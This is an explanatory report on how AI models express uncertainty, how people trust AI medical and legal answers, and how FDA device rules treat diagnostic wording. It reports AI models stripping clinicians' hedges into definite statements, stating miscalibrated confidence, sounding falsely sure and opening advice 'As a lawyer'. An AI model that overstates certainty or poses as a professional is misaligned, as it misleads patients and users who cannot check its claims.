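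A model might use hedges consistently even if people read them differently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was fairly sure, a developer could learn to interpret the word that way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked it the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given hedge.

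These averages predicted confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, but less well on other sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. It rose only from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the average confidence for that model's hedges also varied very little, with a standard deviation of about 8% of the mean. If "probably" and "possibly" go with nearly the same confidence, the reader learns very little from which word the model uses, even if the translation from words to confidence is stable.

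Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from one set to the next. Much of that agreement came from counting plain statements as a category. When Liu and Cohan left plain statements out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With such models, whether an answer contains a hedge matters much more than which hedge it contains.

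Liu and Cohan measured consistency, which can differ from accuracy because a model may give the same wrong answer every time. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy, but in other domains it tracked the consistency of their answers. Even after such training, a model that always gives the same wrong dose for a medicine could therefore state it with high confidence.

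### Putting a known probability into words

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested how nine models put probabilities into words when the prompt supplied the numbers, so the models didn't need to know the answer. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of a probability, such as the chance that a patient has cancer. The model had to choose one of seven terms for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the estimate was. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether it used stronger words for higher values, and deducted points for words it never used.

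For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, ahead of Qwen3-32B at 0.78 and Qwen3-4B at 0.70. Its word choices differed from the values experts give the words by an average of 8 percentage points, compared with 24 to 41 points for the other models in that comparison. All nine models tended to overstate likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. Most of the others had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so GPT-5.4 is more representative of the assistants most people use. A strong model can evidently put a known probability into suitable words, at least when it has to choose from a fixed list.

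The scores for certainty were much lower. Two patients can each have an estimated risk of 30%, but the estimate is less certain if it is based on a dozen similar people rather than thousands. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the estimates. Giving the models a summary of the estimates didn't help, which suggests that they had trouble choosing the words rather than doing the statistics.

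This part of the test may be too harsh. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" was a reasonable phrase for many of them, yet a model lost points if it never wrote "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

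### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

People also paste in a scan report or a hospital letter and ask what it means. A doctor has already chosen how certain to sound, and the assistant has to keep that level of certainty. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested this on 1,200 clinical documents in which they had marked the certainty of 9,184 findings. Small differences in wording can change the level. In their scheme, "concerning for pneumonia" means that pneumonia is probably present, while "concern for pneumonia" only means that someone should check for it.

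Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. They did each task once with a basic instruction and once with an added instruction to preserve uncertain statements and avoid turning them into definite claims. With the basic instruction, the models kept between 33% and 55% of the findings. The percentages below cover only the findings that a model kept.

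| Task and instruction | Findings with the same level of certainty | Findings turned into definite statements |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician, basic | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for a clinician, told to preserve uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for a patient, basic | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewrite for a patient, told to preserve uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The models mostly erred by overstating certainty. They made a finding less certain in only 1% to 2% of cases, but turned about two in five into definite statements under the basic instruction. The explicit instruction helped clinicians more than patients, who need the help more because they are less able to check whether "you have pneumonia" should have been "possible pneumonia".

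Gemini 2.5 Flash could identify many hedges that it would drop while simplifying a text, so recognising them doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. When Du and colleagues showed it a short extract and asked for the level of certainty, it was right 78% of the time. It did worst on "possible", which it tended to confuse with neighbouring levels.

The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the result. A computer program marked the findings, and when two of the researchers checked a sample, they judged 82% of the markings correct. About a third of the findings were firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the table also counts changes other than "possible" becoming "definite". Newer models may also do better. A developer can check this easily by comparing the original hedge with the rewritten one.

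### OpenAI's ranking of outcomes

In its first *Model Spec*, published in May 2024, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also said that, by default, the assistant should give percentages or formal labels such as "high confidence" only if the user asks for them. OpenAI may have removed this default along with the style guidance it retired in October 2026.

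OpenAI's ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and a model's decision to hedge depends on those differences. Suppose, with invented values, that a plain answer scores 10 points if right and −20 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 8 if right and −4 if wrong, and no answer scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average score is 10p − 20(1 − p) for a plain answer and 8p − 4(1 − p) for a hedged one. The plain answer is better than the hedged one only if p is above 89%, and the hedged answer is better than none if p is above 33%. If the penalty for a plain wrong answer were 6 points instead of 20, the plain answer would be better than the hedged one whenever p was above 50%. A developer could reasonably use the larger penalty for drug doses and the smaller one for film trivia, and both would fit OpenAI's ranking. To apply these thresholds,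 the model needs a reliable estimate of p.

The ranking suits questions with one checkable answer, such as the maximum daily dose of a medicine, but it suits diagnosis less well. If an assistant tells everyone who feels dizzy on standing that they have orthostatic hypotension, most of those answers may be confident and right, which the ranking puts first, even though the assistant had no blood pressure reading for any of them. Also, "This may be orthostatic hypotension" isn't wrong if the cause turns out to be something else.

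### Whether assistants should give percentages

Readers understand numbers more uniformly than words, which is a reason not to use words alone by default. The patients on statins were far closer to the truth when given a number. Liu and Cohan found that many models use different hedges for nearly the same level of confidence, a problem that percentages avoid. But a percentage only helps if it is roughly right. Tao and colleagues asked the same models to state their confidence as a number, so those numbers can be compared directly with the hedged answers the models gave when told to hedge if uncertain.

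| Model and question set | ECE, words | ECE, stated number | AUROC, words | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b, NQ-Open | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-120b, PopQA | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

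The stated numbers separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as words in every row, and clearly better in several. But they typically differed from actual accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and on the two easier sets they were further off than the words. The comparison also favours words because it gives each hedge the value an average reader would, which ignores that individual readers differ about what "probably" means but not about "70%".

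Older results are mixed as well. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated in their answers was typically better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, often with about half the error. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which models, when asked, reported an average of 94% confidence in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. They also note that people who are less comfortable with numbers often misread percentages, so a percentage may work best alongside a word for likelihood.

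This evidence supports OpenAI's default for how the model expresses confidence in its own answer. "I'm 80% sure this is a migraine" looks like a measurement, and a user can't see that such statements might be right only half the time. Tao and colleagues tested only factual questions with short answers, so the error could be larger or smaller when a model suggests a diagnosis from a typed description. A developer that has measured calibration on its own users' questions would have better grounds for showing percentages.

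The case for numbers is much stronger when they come from research on patients. "About 1 in 5,000 people who take this medicine get this side effect" is a statement about the medicine that the assistant can look up and cite. Replacing the number with "rare" would discard information and, if readers are like the patients on statins, lead many of them to greatly overestimate the risk.

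## What people understand and do after reading an AI answer

An accurate, well-calibrated answer may not help a reader who misreads or ignores it. Researchers test for this by showing people answers and measuring how much trust they report, whether they agree with the answers or would act on them, and whether their final decisions are right. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, and notes that how much people should rely on advice also depends on its accuracy.

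A change in wording can affect one of these outcomes and not the others. Suppose an assistant tells someone with chest pain, "This is probably indigestion." Adding "but I'm not sure" might lower their trust without changing their plan to stay at home. It might instead persuade them to go to hospital, which would be a much better decision if they are having a heart attack but would waste their evening if they have indigestion. A researcher who measured only trust could not tell whether the added words changed what the person did, or whether the change helped them.

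### People and models in the Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured the quality of decisions made by 1,298 UK adults in a randomised trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient in each scenario should consider.

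Participants imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Three groups could chat with a language model as much as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

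| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

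The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, which implies a success rate of at most about 48% for the control group. It was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. That is slightly below the 47% to 62% that *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reports for lay people in earlier studies. People in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

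The first three rows of the table show where information was lost. Given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation they did so only about 69% of the time. One reason is that people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, though seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could reply. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

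The larger loss came after the model replied. Relevant conditions appeared in about two-thirds of the conversations or more, but in only about a third of participants' final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions in a conversation, and 34% of them were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Even an accurate list of possible causes doesn't help a lay reader who can't tell which one fits. Two participants seem to have relied on the model's manner instead, and one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

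Bean and colleagues' results suggest that a developer has more to gain from helping people use a correct suggestion than from adding medical knowledge to the model. The study did not vary the models' wording, so it does not show that a ranked list or a conditional referral would have worked better.

Readers with medical training may benefit more from AI answers. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The cases and models differed from those in the Oxford trial, so the comparison between the two trials is only suggestive. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

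Simulated patients, though they would be cheaper for developers to test with, were a poor substitute for people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* includes a version of the experiment in which a language model played the patient. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time and the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the human participants did. Their scores on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of care and did not predict which conditions people would name.

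This limits what tests without human readers can show about newer models. For example, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but uses simulated messages. Such a test can show whether a chatbot recommends urgent care when it should, but not whether a person would seek it.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

Participants in the Oxford trial had to find the good suggestions in a whole conversation. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave people the easier task of judging a single reply. They used GPT-3 to answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public. Four doctors rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten answers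 without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek further medical attention, from 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

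People trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They trusted the high-accuracy answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, but the differences in the last two rows were not significant. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed who had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance.

The doctors' replies were a weak comparison. Many read like hurried forum posts, and participants found them harder to understand than the model's. The low-accuracy group was also broad enough to include an answer that one doctor called accurate and three marked "maybe". The experiment therefore shows that lay readers don't notice problems that doctors notice. It is weaker evidence that they would follow dangerous advice, especially since participants only imagined having the symptom.

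*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports similar experiments on legal advice. Participants in the UK read 18 cases about traffic, planning and property law, half with advice from GPT-4o and half with advice from a specialist lawyer. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each piece of advice.

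The 50 people who didn't know the source gave GPT-4o's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 new people, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, 7.08 to 6.82. Another 50 people knew who had written each piece of advice, and their ratings, 7.42 for the model and 7.30 for the lawyers, did not differ significantly. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two sources apart slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59.

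These gaps are small, and people were fairly willing to act on both kinds of advice. Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so a preference for the model could have led to better or worse decisions. In one case, the council had refused someone permission for a metal fence, and GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer said that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, and that rules on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas or listed buildings. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed the model's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

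Wording may explain part of the preference. The researchers point out that lawyers often hedge and give both sides of an argument, while language models tend to sound sure. The model's advice was also shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, and used more complex language, which readers may have mistaken for quality. The experiments did not separate these explanations.

### What a hedge changes

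Researchers can isolate the effect of a hedge only by showing people the same answer with and without it. A team did this in September 2023 with 404 American online workers, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half of the replies were wrong. In one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". Everyone could also search the web.

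| What participants saw | Intention to rely on the system, from 1 to 5 | Agreed with the system's answer | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies without hedges | 3.25 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the replies | 3.36 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the replies | 2.91 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI replies | – | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI used first-person hedges, people agreed with it less often and their final answers were more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Neither kind of hedge changed how competent or honest people said the system was, so a survey of those beliefs alone would not have shown the effect on their decisions. People who saw first-person hedges still did no better than people who had no AI.

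Because half of the replies were right, we can use these figures to estimate roughly how often people agreed with right and wrong replies. Without hedges, they agreed with about 95% of the right replies and 67% of the wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they still agreed with nearly all of the right replies, but with only about 52% of the wrong ones.

This result is surprisingly good because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged reply was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. The hedges seem to have worked by making people check. In the first-person group, people said they searched the web for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the plain ones. Someone who asks why they feel dizzy can't look up the correct answer in the same way, so a hedge may help them less unless it comes with something they can do, such as taking their blood pressure.

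A hedge can prompt people to check an answer only if the model includes one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, which can lead people to rely too much on wrong answers.

Explanations and sources also affect whether readers catch mistakes. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found that adding an explanation made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the answer included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But citations can raise trust even when they give the answer little support, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes. A separate, preliminary experiment suggests that hedges can help. Readers checked citations more often when the answer was hedged, and were then less likely to accept an answer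 that its citation did not support.

Showing people what to do about uncertainty may work better than only marking it. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful passages in a long answer, explains the concern about each and suggests a response. In a study with 18 people, the tool helped them check text more efficiently than confidence markings alone. The study was small and tested an interface rather than the wording of an answer, but a conditional referral similarly tells people what to do about uncertainty.

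### Disclaimers and longer warnings

Randomised tests of disclaimers in AI health answers are scarce. One of the most recent is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which compared a standard disclaimer with much longer warnings. The researchers showed 500 American adults the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. For 116 of them, the only warning was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models and explaining what was wrong in an example conversation.

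The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks, while an added explanation of how language models work made no significant difference. Readers also became less inclined to choose a language model over a web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. Their preference did not change significantly for advice on healthy living or for emotional companionship.

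Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use a language model for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence was higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among people who least enjoy analytical thinking. But confidence is a doubtful sign of good judgement here, because among people who saw only the standard line, those who understood language models least were the most confident about when to rely on them.

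Every group in the experiment saw a warning, so it doesn't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect. It also didn't test whether people made better decisions. A general fall in trust makes people more wary of good answers as well as bad ones. Some of the fall may not last, since participants had just read examples of AI failures and rated the importance of each.

There is even less evidence on financial answers. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer. The finance disclaimer was "This is general information, not financial advice." On average, people rated their trust in the financial paragraphs at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 4.15 for the medical ones.

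Making the disclaimer small, bold or a banner at the top made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. But that rating is hard to interpret, because people who saw a paragraph without a disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 from those who saw one. The paragraphs also avoided specific recommendations, so the study provides little evidence about what people would do if an assistant told them to buy a particular fund. Some participants commented that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. If that reaction is common, a disclaimer could have the opposite of its intended effect.

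Experiments on disclaimers also cover only a small part of what readers now see. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health answers from 41 models, found that 85% advised seeing a professional, while 11% said the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The effect of referrals on readers therefore matters more in practice. The Oxford trial offers only indirect evidence of this effect, finding that people who used a model did not choose significantly more urgent care than the control group.

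### Expert labels and diagnostic labels

How much readers trust an assistant can also depend on the expertise they attribute to it. Shekar and colleagues randomly told each of 100 people that the answers they were about to read came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. The researchers found no such effect for low-accuracy answers, though with only about 33 people per label they could easily have missed one.

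Labels may have mattered in the legal experiments too. People who knew which advice came from a lawyer gave it 7.30, while those who did not know gave it 6.74. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer. Three of GPT-4o's 18 answers also began with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor", and the researchers removed these phrases only for the third experiment. In the first two, some readers may have preferred the model's advice partly because it was presented as a lawyer's. Three answers are too few to explain the whole preference, but a developer could easily test the effect by showing the same advice with and without such an opening.

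A diagnostic label can change what people want to do about a problem even when the facts stay the same. The experiments on this come from ordinary medicine. In 2013, Scherer and colleagues asked parents to imagine a healthy baby who cried and spat up a lot. Some read that the doctor called this gastro-oesophageal reflux disease, and others read no diagnosis. Parents who read the diagnosis were interested in medicine even when told it probably wouldn't work, while parents who read no diagnosis were interested only if they hadn't been told that.

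In the same year, Omer and colleagues asked 394 women how they would want to treat ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts of the breast. When it was called "noninvasive breast cancer", 47% chose surgery, compared with 34% for "breast lesion" and 31% for "abnormal cells".

Participants in both experiments responded to imagined cases, so the effects on real patients could differ. The results still give developers a reason to be careful with diagnostic claims, even true ones. "Your baby has reflux disease" and "Many healthy babies spit up" could both be accurate for the same baby, but parents who read the first may be more likely to ask for a drug.

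### Older and newer models

Most of these experiments used answers from models that are now old. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, and Schneiders and colleagues used GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. The 2023 experiment on hedges used Copilot answers from July of that year. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 answers from January 2026, but they tested warnings and did not repeat any of the earlier experiments.

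Some findings depend more than others on the age of the model tested. A newer model that asks better questions could recover much of what people in the Oxford trial left out of their messages, but it would not necessarily help them choose between the conditions it suggested. Readers' reactions to phrases such as "I'm not sure" probably change more slowly than the models do, but the value of those reactions depends on how often the model is wrong. In the 2023 experiment, first-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong replies by about 15 percentage points. That prevents seven or eight errors per 100 replies if half of the replies are wrong, but only one or two if a tenth are wrong.

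## Intended use: when wording makes software a medical device

A diagnostic claim can change how the law treats the software that makes it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Makers of many devices need the agency's permission before they can sell them. Whether a product is a device depends mainly on its intended use, which is the purpose the law attributes to its maker. What the product tells people can be part of the evidence for that purpose.

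The statutory definition of a device, which the FDA quotes in *General Wellness* (2026), covers an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". It also covers articles intended to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. Congress has since excluded some kinds of software. If a product is still a device, the FDA can announce that it does not intend to enforce the rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The maker can then sell the product without the usual review while the policy lasts.

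### The evidence of intent

*Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), the federal regulation at 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Outside evidence establishes this intent, whatever those people privately had in mind. The examples below show what each kind of evidence might look like for an AI assistant.

| Kind of evidence | Possible example |
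|---|---|
| Labelling claims | An app store page that promises to "find out what's causing your symptoms" |
| Advertising | A film in which a user learns the cause of a rash |
| Statements by the company or its representatives | An executive's remark that the app can replace a visit to the doctor |
| Design or composition | A series of questions about symptoms that ends with a named condition |
| Circumstances of distribution | Sales aimed at people with one disease |
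| Known use | Company data showing that people use the app to diagnose themselves |

The FDA revised this regulation in 2021. Under the old wording, the maker's expressions determined intent, but now they are one way of showing it. According to the law firm Sidley (2021), the FDA explained that promotional claims are not required and that it may use any relevant evidence, direct or circumstantial. A company therefore can't keep a product outside device law just by leaving medicine out of its adverts.

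Under the regulation, if health care providers use an FDA-cleared device for a purpose it wasn't cleared for, the maker's knowledge of this is not enough by itself to show that it intends the new use. This gives little protection to the maker of a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot has no clearance and its users are mostly not health care providers.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

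In 2025, WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, launched Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimated a user's daily blood pressure from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP regarded this as a wellness feature, exempt because Congress doesn't count software as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. After two meetings with the company, the FDA concluded in a July 2025 warning letter that the feature was an unauthorised device (*WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, 2025).

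The FDA mainly argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, even if the maker mentions neither condition. It noted that it had cleared other blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention these conditions. It also cited WHOOP's wording and design. On its website, WHOOP promised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and suggested that higher blood pressure might be a sign of poor sleep. The display placed each reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range.

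WHOOP had added disclaimers, but the FDA decided that they could not outweigh what the feature was designed to do. It said some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which it took as evidence that the disclaimers weren't working. The agency also worried that a falsely low reading could lead someone with high blood pressure to delay treatment, since the condition often has no symptoms that would alert them to the mistake.

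Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, criticised the main argument on the grounds that if a link with diagnosis were enough, bathroom scales would be medical devices, because doctors use weight to diagnose obesity. This is a good objection to the idea that a measurement alone makes a product a device, but a weaker defence of the gauge, which sorted the measurement into better and worse ranges. Karow also thought that the FDA had read "higher", which compares users with their own baseline, as "high", which compares them with a clinical threshold. Karow considered "medical-grade" insights the most damaging phrase for WHOOP.

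The FDA changed its policy in January 2026. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that no bodily measurement now automatically disqualifies a product from wellness status, which depends on the product's intended use, claims and risk. One of the FDA's new examples, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, closely resembles WHOOP's product. It can qualify as a wellness product if its blood pressure values are validated and none of its claims implies medical use.

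The FDA closed the case in June 2026. In its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), the agency said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements for the feature "as modified", and that this applied to no other product. WHOOP told MedTech Dive that it had moved the boundaries on the dial so that users would not think the dial was classifying their blood pressure clinically. The FDA did not say that the feature had never been a device, or that disclaimers would have been enough without the other changes. Because the policy and the product both changed, the outcome doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

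### What a wellness product can tell its user

The FDA's wellness guidance of 6 January 2026 lets makers claim that a wellness product helps with things such as sleep, fitness or stress, as long as the claim doesn't mention a disease. They can also link a healthy habit to a chronic disease, but only if the link is well accepted and the wording is hedged. For example, the FDA accepts the claim that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but not the claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

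When a reading is outside the range for wellness use, a wristband can also display a notification suggesting that a professional's evaluation may be helpful. The FDA limits what else the notification can include. The invented messages below show how those limits would apply.

| Message | Within the limits? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This reading is outside the range for wellness use. A health professional's evaluation may be helpful." | Yes | It names no condition and gives no diagnosis |
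| "This reading is abnormal." | No | It describes the reading as abnormal |
| "This reading is above 130/80." | No | It applies a clinical threshold |
| "This may be hypertension." | No | It names a condition, and the hedge makes no difference |
| "Ask your doctor about raising your dose." | No | It recommends treatment |

These limits largely rule out conditional referrals and favour a vague suggestion to see someone. Danzis and Dworkin point out a similar difficulty for designers, who must flag a reading as out of range without implying that anything is wrong. They also note that makers may show clinical values only after validating them, but may not advertise clinical accuracy.

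An assistant that answers questions about symptoms could hardly stay within these limits. Even OpenAI's approved answer about dizziness names orthostatic hypotension and tells the user when to see a doctor. The assistant's maker therefore can't rely on the wellness policy and has to argue that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment at all. Such answers don't make the assistant a device, because a medical encyclopaedia also names conditions.

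### Why the exemption for decision support leaves out patients

Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps professionals make decisions about patients. To be excluded, the software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The example in the last column is a tool for a doctor seeing a dizzy patient.

| Criterion | What the software must do | The dizzy patient |
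|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | It may use a recorded blood pressure reading, but not analyse a heart trace |
| 2 | Display or analyse medical information | It uses symptoms, medicines and clinical guidelines |
| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health care professional | It gives the doctor a list of likely causes |
| 4 | Let the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently | It cites the guideline and notes that nobody has measured standing blood pressure |

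Software for patients falls outside the exemption because criteria 3 and 4 both require a health care professional, which the FDA defines as someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. The agency states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and one example it gives is an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. Software that writes "Orthostatic hypotension is most likely; check standing blood pressure" could therefore be exempt if the reader is a doctor but a device if the reader is the patient.

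Experiments on readers give this distinction some support. The exemption depends on the reader being able to judge a recommendation independently, but in the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers trusted low-accuracy answers about as much as doctors' answers. Software that counts as a device doesn't always need clearance, however. The FDA still applies its older policies to patient software, and under some of them it does not enforce the requirements for products it considers low-risk.

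Criterion 1 affects assistants that accept pictures. The FDA counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if it was taken for another reason. Software that judges whether a mole in a phone photo is malignant is therefore a device, even when a dermatologist uses it. A tool that summarises a radiologist's written findings for the radiologist to review can avoid being classed as a device under this criterion, as long as it doesn't analyse the scan.

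Urgency also affects whether software counts as a device. The FDA thinks that a clinician who has to act at once has too little time to check the basis for a recommendation, and that people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that alerts a clinician to possible sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if each alert comes with a thorough explanation.

### When software gives a single answer

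Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, exempt software had to offer a professional a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to add artificial choices when clinical guidelines clearly supported a single option. In the January 2026 version, the FDA says it will use enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption. Its diagnostic example is software that names one condition "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable".

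A score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9 would rarely meet that standard, because many people who reach this cutoff do not have depression. A tool that used only the score would do better to recommend a diagnostic interview than to name depression as the single diagnosis.

The 2022 guidance also kept risk scores outside the exemption. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) notes that the new version drops this language. The FDA's examples for enforcement discretion now include software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but the agency still intends to oversee software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours.

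The change is less secure than an exemption in the statute. Danzis and Dworkin stress that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law, so a later administration could withdraw the policy. They add that the agency does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one recommendation is appropriate. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* (2026) reports that the FDA issued both January documents without a public comment period.

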